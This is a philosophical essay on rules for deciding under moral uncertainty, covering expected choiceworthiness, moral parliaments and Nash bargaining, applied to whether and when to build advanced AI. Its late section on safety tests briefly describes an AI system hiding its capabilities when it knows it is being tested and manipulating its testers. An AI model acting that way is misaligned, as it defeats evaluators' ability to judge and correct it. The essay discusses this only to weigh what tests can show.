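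One could stop at the first level, as Harman and Weatherson do, by denying that moral doubt matters. Tarsney's main objection to this uses a case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. Someone has equal credence in two moral theories. A safe option scores 0 on both. A risky option will lead to one of two equally likely outcomes. On the first theory the outcomes score 1 and −2, and on the second they score −2 and 1. The risky option has an expected score of −0.5 on either theory, so she should play safe whichever is true. But suppose she knows the first outcome will occur if and only if the first theory is true. The risky option is then certain to score 1 on the true theory. If she ignored her moral doubt, she would still have to choose the safe option, which she knows is worse.

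Tarsney therefore stops one level up, at the enkratic principle, on which a rational person responds appropriately to her beliefs about what she has reason to do. What it is rational for her to choose depends on her moral beliefs but not on her beliefs about rationality. Tarsney uses MEC as his example of the principle, but adds that a rule allowing other attitudes to risk would serve the argument equally well. A bounded rule could therefore take MEC's place.

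Baker describes a similar escape, which combines four claims: the "ought" of moral uncertainty is an ought of practical rationality; one decision theory governs both factual and moral uncertainty; that theory isn't fanatical; and *hard externalism* is true of decision theory, though not of morality. On this view, a person who is unsure which decision theory is correct should still follow the correct one. If the correct theory is a bounded rule with a limit of 100, the decision-maker ought to Delay, even if she is 90% sure that MEC is correct.

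This rules out the table in which the infinite score reappeared, because there is no longer any calculation over rules. But it gives no evidence that the correct rule has a limit, or that the limit is below 3,050. If MEC is correct, the decision-maker ought to choose Never, however sure she is of the limit. The argument depends entirely on Baker's third claim, and Beckstead and Thomas's paradox is a reason to doubt that claim.

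Anyone who takes this approach must also justify treating moral doubt differently from doubt about rationality. Tarsney answers that a person can believe an option is irrational without believing there is a reason against it. She can respond correctly to every moral reason she thinks she has while holding false views about which response is rational. This is plausible if the rule for handling moral doubt belongs to rationality, but MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether it does or is itself a moral requirement. If it is a moral requirement, doubt about the limit is doubt about her moral reasons, and Tarsney's answer does not justify leaving out MEC's infinite score.

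## What would a moral parliament decide?

A limit on moral stakes has to be set on a common scale, but the moral parliament doesn't need such a scale. It replaces the weighted sum with an imagined negotiation in which delegates for each theory bargain over what the decision-maker should do and then vote.

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009) first described it publicly in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain for support on various issues, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor that gets things roughly right. He imagines someone who gives 90% probability to moral egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarians could give up their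 influence on minor issues in return for influence on the ones they think matter most. The person might then donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

In the running example, a parliament of 100 has 60 delegates for the present-people theory, 38 for the future-generations theory and two for the ban.

### How the delegates vote

Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 present-people delegates would win every vote and have no reason to bargain with the other 40. Bostrom avoids this by having delegates believe that an option with 38% of the votes has a 38% chance of winning, which makes even a small group's votes worth bargaining for. Each delegate has one vote on each motion, and before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*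 (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops Bostrom's idea under the name proportional chances voting.

The delegates are wrong about this, because the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord add this deception so that the decision-maker never ends up, by bad luck, with an option that almost every delegate opposed. A real parliament would soon notice it, but the designer of an imaginary one can stipulate that its members don't.

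Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence in a utilitarian theory that counts only humans, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against ever eating pork. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the clams and nobody strongly opposes the curry. They admit that the example lacks the detail needed for a formal verdict. The 40 human-welfare delegates would accept the curry only if they preferred it to a 40% chance of the pie.

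Newberry and Ord also show that other rules can be described as parliaments. If every delegate scores the options honestly and nobody negotiates, the option with the highest total wins, so the parliament is equivalent to MEC. The parliament therefore adds negotiation to MEC, and reaching a verdict on the running example requires some account of how that negotiation would end.

### Bargaining as a formula

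Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave the voting out and borrow a solution from the mathematician John Nash. They start from a disagreement point d, which is whatever happens if the talks fail. A contract is acceptable only if no theory ranks it below d. Among the acceptable contracts, the parliament picks the one with the largest value of

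Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(d))^pᵢ,

where uᵢ(a) is the value of contract a on theory i and pᵢ is the credence in that theory. The formula takes each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raises it to the power of the credence and multiplies the results together. A contract may be a lottery over the options, and each theory ranks lotteries by expected value.

Multiplying the parties' gains favours contracts that share them more equally. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) compares a contract that gives two equally weighted parties gains of 4 each with one that gives them gains of 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both contracts, but their product is 16 in the first and 12 in the second.

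The formula also makes a theory's scale irrelevant. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by k multiplies its gain from every contract by k, so every product is multiplied by kᵖ and their order stays the same. For example, multiplying the ban's scores by a million at 2% credence makes every product about 1.32 times as large. Adding a constant to a theory's scores makes no difference either, because it cancels when we subtract uᵢ(d). Amplifying a theory therefore doesn't increase its influence, as under the equal-say methods, but nobody has to measure the theory's spread first. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

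An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrates bargaining between moral theories. Flooding has trapped ten giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Someone can block either shaft and save only the animals in it, or block neither and save some of the animals in both. She gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, which counts all the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe. If bargaining fails, each theory has a 50% chance of determining her choice.

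| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Coin toss between the two shafts | 15 | 7.5 |

Both sides prefer blocking neither to the coin toss, so they agree on it, although neither ranks it first.

### The running example with a flat ban

We now suppose that, if the talks fail, each theory's favourite option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the random dictator point. In the running example, it gives a 60% chance of Proceed, 38% of Delay and 2% of Never. The calculations for this example use its stipulated numbers and don't come from the cited works.

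| Theory | Proceed | Delay | Never | The 60/38/2 lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-people welfare | 100 | 70 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Future-generations theory | 0 | 100 | 50 | 39 |
| Flat ban | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Graded ban | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.324 |

The last column gives the least that each party will accept. Under a flat ban, the ban's delegates refuse any contract with less than a 2% chance of Never. If the chance of Never is exactly 2%, the future-generations delegates need at least a 38% chance of Delay to reach 39 points, and the present-people delegates need at least a 60% chance of Proceed to reach 86.6 points. These minimums add up to 100%, so the parties have nothing left to bargain over.

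Raising the chance of Never doesn't help, because the probabilities would then total more than 100%. Each extra percentage point of Never lets the chance of Delay fall by half a point, but the chance of Proceed must then rise by 0.35 of a point to make up the present-people theory's loss. The 60/38/2 lottery is therefore the only contract that all three parties accept. The ban's delegates have nothing to trade, because they hold only a 2% chance of Never and no other option is worth anything to them.

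### The running example with a graded ban

Delegates for a graded ban prefer Delay to Proceed, so they can trade their chance of Never for a higher chance of Delay. Let q be the chance of Delay under a contract that rules out Never, so that the chance of Proceed is 1 − q.

- The present-people theory gets 100 − 30q, which is at least 86.6 if q is at most 44.7%.
- The future-generations theory gets 100q, which is at least 39 if q is at least 39%.
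- The graded ban gets 0.8q, which is at least 0.324 if q is at least 40.5%.

All three parties therefore accept any q from 40.5% to 44.7%. The Nash solution is the q that maximizes

(13.4 − 30q)^0.6 × (100q − 39)^0.38 × (0.8q − 0.324)^0.02.

The product is highest at about a 41.4% chance of Delay, and including any chance of Never would lower it. The parliament therefore agrees on roughly a 59% chance of Proceed and a 41% chance of Delay. In terms of votes, the ban's two delegates switch to Delay, and in return one or two of the present-people delegates do the same. The present-people theory gains one point and the future-generations theory gains 2.4. The graded ban's only gain is that the expected added risk of extinction falls from 6.76% to 6.69%.

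Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same fallback for choices like this one, a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning is proportional to its credence. But they leave out the exponents, so credence affects the fallback and not the product. On our numbers, the graded ban does slightly better, with 57% for Proceed and 43% for Delay. The drawback is that splitting the present-people theory into two identical copies would give it two factors in the product and move the deal back towards Proceed.

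### A lottery or a single option?

If the parliament's output is a lottery, the decision-maker should use a random device to decide whether to take a 10% risk of ending humanity. If the most popular option wins, she should Proceed under either version of the ban. In that case, the graded ban's delegates gave up their chance of Never in exchange for a shift of three percentage points towards Delay, which has no effect. They thought they had lowered the expected risk to 6.69%, but the actual added risk is 10%.

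Kaczmarek and colleagues face the same choice in a case about pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, in front of a trolley to save two strangers. Someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it. The two theories have nothing to trade, so the model gives a 10% chance of killing George. One of the three finds randomizing plausible here, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, which recommends the option the lottery would be most likely to select. They argue that a theory of moral uncertainty should give a person a definite plan of action.

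This seems right for George, but it brings back much of the majority's power. If the delegates for a theory with 60% credence refuse to trade, they get exactly what they want. The hidden rule also creates a problem, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes as a dilemma about what the delegates know. Delegates who believe in the lottery have no reason to concentrate their votes on one option. Suppose the 60 present-people delegates each vote for a different launch date, all of which they consider equally good, and the 38 future-generations delegates each vote for a different length of delay. Each of those options gets one vote, so the option of never building the system wins with two, though 98 delegates voted to build it. Approval voting, in which delegates can support every option they find acceptable,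 would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord didn't design the trick for that system.

The ban's delegates may not be able to take part in a lottery at all. Our table gives a flat ban 0.02 points for a 2% chance of Never, as if its delegates wanted to make a violation less likely. But agreeing to the 60/38/2 lottery itself adds to the risk of extinction, so a strict flat ban forbids it just as firmly as it forbids Proceed. Its delegates would then gain nothing from any contract short of a guaranteed Never, which the present-people delegates reject. The ban's factor in the product would be zero, so every acceptable contract would tie at zero.

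In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves reports that the formula breaks down in the same way, and "falls near-silent", when a person has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. We can avoid this by leaving out the strict ban's factor, but then that ban has no influence. The other two parties divide its 2% between them, and the result is again about 59% Proceed and 41% Delay.

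### Infinite stakes inside the parliament

A theory that treats extinction as infinitely bad, and compares options only by how likely they make it, overrides every other theory in the weighted sum. In the parliament, its delegates have ordinary preferences. They prefer a 2% risk to a 10% risk and consider a 6% risk exactly halfway between the two. Numbers from 0 to 1 can express these preferences, and if only the added risks count, the numbers are the graded ban's 0, 0.8 and 1. The infinity arises from comparing the badness of extinction with the value of welfare on another theory, which the parliament never does.

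If we also count risks from other causes, the total risk is 11% for Proceed, 3% for Delay and 5% for Never. This theory's two delegates would then vote for Delay, along with the 38 from the future-generations theory. With no delegate voting for Never, the result would be a lottery with a 60% chance of Proceed and a 40% chance of Delay.

Delegates for a theory like this are unusually good trading partners when the parliament has several issues to settle, because they care about only one of them. Suppose the decision-maker must also spend a large budget on either hospitals or a seed vault that cuts extinction risk by one in a million. Both welfare theories favour the hospitals, and the choice is worth 100 points on the present-people theory. If the talks fail, the two risk-minimizing delegates have a 2% chance of sending the money to the vault.

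The present-people delegates gain 2 points if the others give up that chance. They lose 0.3 points for each percentage point of probability that moves from Proceed to Delay, so they would agree to move up to 6.7 percentage points in return. That would lower the expected risk of extinction by about half a percentage point, more than 200,000 times the reduction that the two delegates gave up. With nine such budgets on the agenda, the present-people delegates would gain enough to agree to move the whole 60% chance of Proceed to Delay.

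A flat ban's delegates could do the same if they would otherwise vote for the vault. The present-people theory rates Never 86.6 points below the lottery, while the future-generations theory prefers Never to the lottery. At 2 points a budget, trading 44 budgets would be enough to secure Never for certain. The ban has no veto here, since its delegates give something up for the result and the other parties are no worse off by their own standards. This is the kind of concession Bostrom had in mind, although an absolutist with other firm prohibitions would have less to offer.

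### What happens if the talks fail?

The decision-maker's situation doesn't determine the disagreement point, because her theories aren't really negotiating. Besides the lottery, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a point at which every theory gets its worst available result, and a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. In the running example, doing nothing means Never. Each cell below gives the chances of Proceed, Delay and Never, in that order.

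| If the talks fail | With a flat ban | With a graded ban |
|---|---|---|
| Each favourite wins in proportion to credence | 60 / 38 / 2 | 59 / 41 / 0 |
| Every theory gets its worst result | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Never | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

In the second row, Delay does well because both welfare theories rate it far above a failure to agree, by 70 points on one and 100 on the other. In the third row, the default already gives the ban's delegates what they want. A contract needs everyone's consent, so they refuse all offers, and Never wins at any credence in the ban above zero. Without them, the delegates of the two welfare theories would have agreed on Delay. The ban has a veto again, this time because of the unanimity rule combined with this default.

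Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an exact condition for a milder version of this problem. Suppose there are two theories and two options, with theory 1 favouring a₁ and theory 2 favouring a₂. The parliament chooses a₂ outright if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))].

The right-hand side is small when failure to agree would score far lower on theory 1 than theory 2's preferred option, which weakens theory 1's bargaining position however many delegates it has. Let a₁ be Proceed and a₂ be Never, with 98% credence in the present-people theory and 2% in the flat ban. If failure to agree would score −10,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1. The left-hand side is 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, so Never wins.

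The lottery is the most defensible default. Kaczmarek and colleagues justify their version by treating each theory as the owner of a share of the person's resources, free to use it as it likes unless it agrees to a trade. The worst-result point has no similar justification. It also depends on which bad options are on the list, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest counting only options that no other option improves on by every theory's standards. But the idea that theories own shares is also a metaphor, and the decision ranges from probably building the system at once to never building it, depending on which default is chosen.

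### Threats

A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion worried that delegates might threaten to adopt an extremely negative policy to gain leverage. The lottery default rules this out by assuming that each party uses its share for its own favourite option. Without that assumption, the future-generations delegates could threaten to vote for Never instead of Delay if the talks fail. The fallback would then be a 60% chance of Proceed and a 40% chance of Never. This would lower the fallback score of their own theory from 39 points to 20, and that of the present-people theory from 86.6 to 60. With a graded ban, the threat moves the Nash solution from a 41% chance of Delay to about 68%.

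Newberry and Ord discuss the similar problem of delegates who misreport their preferences, and argue that a designer can sidestep it because the delegates are imaginary. This is a fair answer for threats too, since a theory's willingness to make them is no evidence that it is true, and so nothing is lost by forbidding them. But it means that the model borrows only some features of real bargaining, and someone has to choose those features on other grounds.

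### The agenda and the options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection to their own approach is about how decisions are grouped. In their example, Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving a million dollars to homeless people and giving it to reduce extinction risk.

| (Utilitarian score, common-sense score) | Kill one | Let two die |
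|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the parliament takes the two choices together, the utilitarians concede on killing and in return get the money for extinction risk, and both theories score 9. If it takes the choices one at a time, neither side has anything to offer, so the parliament flips a coin for each, and both theories get an expected score of 0. MEC gives the same result either way, as long as every theory treats the two issues as separate.

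Only a single session that covered every choice in a person's life would remove the problem completely, and nobody could hold one. Newberry and Ord accept this as a cost of avoiding fanaticism and recommend using common sense to decide what to put to a vote. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose decisionism, the principle that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so under this principle she should let two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk. This works for Jenny, but it makes the verdict depend on how far ahead someone can plan. A better planner with the same credences would give the ban's delegates more to trade with.

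Adding an option can matter as much as adding an issue. Suppose there is also a short delay that adds a 5% risk and scores 92 on the present-people theory and 60 on the future-generations theory. If the ban is graded, all three parties prefer the short delay to the lottery, and the Nash solution selects it with certainty. If the ban is flat, the Nash solution gives the short delay about a 93% chance, Proceed 5% and Never 2%. With the ban left out, MEC would still choose the longer Delay, by 80 points to 78. Newberry and Ord count this tendency to compromise as a strength of the parliament, since MEC tends to favour options that one theory rates very highly. It is an advantage for a decision-maker who can invent such compromise options.

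The Nash formula can recommend a compromise without preferring it to a gamble between extremes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a philanthropist torn between a charity for poor people and one for animals. The formula can recommend splitting his money, as many people would. But if each theory values each additional dollar for its cause equally, the formula gives the same rating to a weighted coin toss that sends the whole sum to one charity. People who like to split their donations rarely consider the coin toss just as good. In the running example, the formula would likewise give the same rating to a moderate policy and a gamble between extremes with the same expected scores, even when one of the extremes can't be undone.

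Newberry and Ord also concede that a parliament's preferences can be cyclic. If three theories with equal credence rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A person who faced these choices one after another could make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series.

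### Stakes within a single decision

Because rescaling changes nothing, the parliament's decision can't reflect that a choice is far more serious under one theory than under another. In Greaves's example, someone is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. With only two options, there is nothing to trade, so the formula has her eat meat with a probability of 90%.

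A moral parliament can reflect how much one difference between options matters on a theory, compared with other differences on the same theory. Suppose Proceed scored 71 rather than 100 on the present-people theory, so that the theory's delegates were almost indifferent between Proceed and Delay but still strongly opposed Never. With a graded ban at 2%, the chance of Delay would rise from 41% to about 95%, because those delegates would accept Delay to remove the 2% chance of Never.

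With a flat ban, however, the result stays at 60/38/2. If we remove the ban and divide its credence between the other two theories as before, Proceed has a 61% chance and Delay 39%. The present-people delegates then refuse to give up one point to save the others a hundred, because nobody has anything to offer them in return. A method is hard to defend if a 2% credence in a graded ban raises the chance of Delay from 39% to 95% for reasons that have little to do with what the ban's delegates prefer.

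In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, though they thought bargaining's resistance to fanaticism was the best reason to disagree. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they were more even-handed, concluding that the approach is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than MEC, a verdict Kaczmarek and colleagues quote.

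### Should a small party be able to block?

An absolutist will object that the procedure misunderstands her view, because delegates who trade their votes treat a prohibition as negotiable. Constitutions usually protect some rights from ordinary majorities, so she might ask for a rule that blocks any option a party considers absolutely forbidden.

Such a rule would restore the ban's veto at any credence, since its two delegates could block both Proceed and Delay. It would also have to apply to all delegates. If the decision-maker gave 1% credence to the absolute duty to rescue, its single delegate could block Never, leaving no option. A minimum size for blocking parties would prevent this, but it would bring back trimming's sharp cut-off and its need for a rule about which theories to count together. The lottery already gives each theory power to block in proportion to its credence, which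 for the ban is a 2% chance of Never, but the hidden plurality rule removes that power.

The larger parties might prefer to expel the ban. The *Polymath-style attack* discussion raises this as a question of stability for an AI system that combines several value systems and is building its successor. The value systems that would be kept have reason to favour dropping the others. In the running example, both welfare theories would gain if their delegates expelled the ban's delegates and divided the 2%, giving Proceed a 60.5% chance and Delay 39.5%. A designer who wants credence to determine influence would have to forbid expulsions as well as threats.

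An absolutist's best case for special protection is that extinction can't be reversed, which the other parties can also recognize. If proceeding goes wrong, the parliament can never meet again, but if it decides not to build, it can reconsider the next year. The parliament could therefore require a two-thirds majority for any motion that risks extinction, with Never as the result if no motion passes. Proceed would fail with 60 votes, but Delay would pass with 98 because both welfare theories prefer it to Never. The ban has two delegates and would need more than a third of the seats to block a motion on its own.

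## What do these rules say about building advanced AI?

A two-thirds majority rule would lead the decision-maker to Delay, which is also the most common verdict among the other rules. The table gives each rule's verdict on the running example when the flat ban has 2% credence. The last column gives the credence in the ban above which Never wins, if the two welfare theories keep splitting the remaining credence 60 to 38. These figures and the later calculations about the example depend on its assumed numbers.

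| Rule | Verdict at 2% | Never wins above |
|---|---|---|
| MEC with an infinite penalty, lexical pairs or surreal numbers | Never | Any credence above zero |
| MEC with a penalty of ten million points | Never | About 1 in 160,000 |
| MEC with a penalty of 1,000 points | Delay | 5.9% |
| MEC with the future-generations theory matched to the ban on Delay's risk | Delay | 44% |
| 2% trim | Delay | 2% |
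| Median | Proceed | 50% |
| My Favourite Theory | Proceed | 38% |
| Equal ranges, equal variance or the Borda rule | Delay | 38% to 41% |
| Fixed sum | Delay | 28% |
| Limit of 100 on the stakes | Delay | 33% |
| Limit of 10,000 on the stakes | Never | 0.6% |
| Parliament, decided by lottery | 60% Proceed, 38% Delay, 2% Never | No threshold, since the chance of Never equals the credence |
| Parliament, most popular option wins | Proceed | 38% |
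| Parliament, unanimity needed and Never the default | Never | Any credence above zero |
| Parliament, two-thirds needed for any risk | Delay | 33% |

Only rules that follow the theory with most of the credence, regardless of the stakes on other theories, choose Proceed outright. The choice is Never when the ban's penalty is unlimited or very large, or when any party can block a deal. Most of the remaining rules favour Delay and would switch to Never only for someone with substantial credence in the ban. On Harman's or Weatherson's view, these rules don't matter, because the decision-maker ought to choose Never if the ban is true and can disregard the ban if it is false.

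MacAskill and colleagues find the same dependence in arguments about vegetarianism and abortion. Some philosophers have argued that anyone with moral doubts about eating meat or abortion should avoid them to be safe, but the verdict changes with the credences and with how one compares the theories. Moral uncertainty alone doesn't settle either question, or whether to build advanced AI. The credences and comparisons matter at least as much as the rule, and the ones we have used so far are invented.

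### Bostrom's case for building soon

We assumed that the present-people theory favours Proceed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes an argument that comes close to supporting this. He takes a person-affecting perspective, considering only the interests of people now alive, and asks when they should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

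His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, their yearly risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives them about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. More generally, launching is better for the living when

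x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The threshold depends heavily on the promised gain. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% is the risk at which life expectancy stops rising, not the risk that anyone is permitted to impose. Bostrom writes that his models don't by themselves support any policy. Replying to critics online, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but it might be one caucus in a moral parliament. In the running example, that caucus has 60 of the 100 seats.

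Bostrom also notes that one could read x as the expected share of humanity that dies. As one critic pointed out, the model then treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Most people would think it monstrous to kill a tenth of humanity for the sake of longer lives. Someone who cares at all about later generations should think the 10% chance of extinction even worse, since it might leave nobody to carry on. The ban forbids that risk but doesn't cover the certain deaths, because killing a tenth of humanity need not threaten the species. So the ban can't be anyone's only objection to gambling with other people's lives.

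### How long is a delay worth?

Bostrom's next model lets the launch wait while safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is p₀ today and falls at a continuous rate r, a launch after t years gives people now alive an expected

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

further years. The first term is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is the life afterwards, discounted for the chance of dying while they wait and the chance that the launch kills everyone. The best waiting time is

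t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the logarithm isn't positive. We can apply the formula to Proceed's 10% risk, with m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400 as in Bostrom's model.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4% |
| 70% | 1.3 years | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1.0 years | 1.0% |

Waiting to build advanced AI is worthwhile only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 20% a year. The best wait is short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile when progress is very slow. Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is moderate.

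The model also undermines the score of 70 that we gave Delay on the present-people theory. That score corresponds to a wait of nearly 18 years. Proceed, with its 10% risk, gives people now alive 1,260 expected years, and a launch at 2% risk gives them more if it comes within about 3.5 years. If the safety work took two years, the present-people theory would rank Delay first, as the future-generations theory already does. My Favourite Theory, the median and the parliament's popular vote would then all recommend Delay.

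Even a 3.5-year wait is probably too short, because the model overstates deaths during a short wait about threefold. It assumes a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40, which implies 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The 1 in 40 rate is right as an average over a lifetime, but most people now alive are not old. At the actual death rate, the 640 million expected lives saved by cutting the extinction risk from 10% to 2% equal about ten years of ordinary deaths.

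That comparison treats letting people die as equivalent to killing them, and on that assumption the extra risk from Proceed outweighs a year's deaths by about ten to one. MacAskill and colleagues describe an ordinary morality on which killing one person is 1,000 times as bad as letting one die. On that view, the extra risk outweighs a year's deaths by about 10,000 to one, and even a wait of centuries would be justified. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how long a pause should last.

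In Bostrom's richer models, caring less about the distant future favours a later launch, as does risk aversion about years of life. The prospect of a much better life after the launch favours an earlier one, though beyond some point further improvement makes little difference. He also divides the wait into the time before a system is ready and a pause between its completion and its release. He expects safety work to go fastest just after completion, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to complete the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

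### Would anyone accept that gamble?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström thinks the leading AI companies have even more reason for restraint, because they put eight billion lives at risk, nobody can reliably estimate the odds, and, unlike the driver, they haven't asked the people they endanger. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety is morally impermissible.

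In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that the models measure well-being and largely ignore what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, let alone a risk of 20% or 95%.

Risk aversion about length of life can't easily explain such answers. Someone who refuses a 10% risk must think 1,400 years are worth less than 1.12 times as much as 40 years, and someone who refuses a 1% risk must think they are worth barely 1% more. If we assume a typical degree of risk aversion, which Bostrom takes from health economics, the break-even risk in the simplest model falls only from 97% to about 93%. So either people haven't grasped what 1,400 healthy years would be, or they care about something besides their own years, such as their children, the survival of humanity or not having someone else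 gamble with their lives. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would mean that a theory based only on years of life is a poor model of what present people have at stake.

### Does anyone defend the ban itself?

Häggström reaches a conclusion close to the ban but rejects its principle. He wouldn't object to a taxi manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ risk of death, or to an AI system with the same chance of ending civilization, since crossing a street is probably more dangerous to the world. He hesitates when the chance is one in a million. He would take the expected toll of 8,000 deaths very seriously, but he doesn't think multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can settle the matter alone.

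There must be a highest acceptable risk somewhere between those risks and certain extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's Faust parameter and puts his own at 2%, partly because advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he estimates as a double-digit percentage. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Delay adds exactly 2%, so on Aaronson's figure humanity could take that risk about once.

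In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker rejects a deontological ban for a similar reason. He argues that raising other people's risk of death isn't enough by itself to rule out an act, because everyone does it daily. A driver may run someone over, and a person who plays outside might catch the illness that wipes out humanity. This is a strong objection to a rule that forbids such risks however small they are. A defender of the ban could reply that ordinary life imposes these risks on everyone for everyone's benefit, whereas a few companies are creating the risk from advanced AI, but she would then be defending a narrower rule.

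The best-known recent call for prohibition doesn't depend on an absolute rule either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI because they consider disaster almost certain. Bostrom reads them as wanting to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Under his own go/no-go model, people should not launch if the risk is above 97%. Someone can therefore support a worldwide prohibition while giving no credence to a moral theory that forbids any risk of extinction.

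Another difficulty is that the ban could concern either the risk given the evidence people have or the real danger. Häggström discusses an atomic test that Teller worried might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists reported that this was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and we now know that ignition was impossible. The ban forbade the test on the first reading but not on the second, though nobody could have been sure beforehand that the second allowed it. An AI developer has only her evidence, and no evidence will reduce the risk to exactly zero.

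### Can tests show when to stop waiting?

Passing safety tests can't satisfy a flat ban on extinction risk, since a system that passes every test may still be dangerous, but tests matter a great deal to Bostrom's argument for a late pause. In his testing model, the developer first considers the risk equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, she runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

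If we ignore safety progress between tests, her average estimate falls from 50% to about 20% after one pass and about 12% after two.

Häggström thinks current tests aren't reliable enough for this purpose. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet in use, and a system that knows it is being tested may hide what it can do. If the three most dangerous kinds of system in Bostrom's model always pass, a pass raises the average risk estimate from 50% to about 51%. Bostrom assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail, which Häggström disputes.

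Häggström adds that testing exposes the testers to the system, and a system that is good at manipulation could influence them before anyone has measured that skill. If so, an absolutist should pause before the system exists. Bostrom would pause once it exists, because he thinks a pause improves safety most at that stage.

### A higher risk

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk answered a survey about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The respondents already worried about these dangers, and disempowerment includes futures in which humans survive without control. So 25% isn't an estimate of the extinction risk from one launch, but we can use it to see what the rules imply when the risk is larger.

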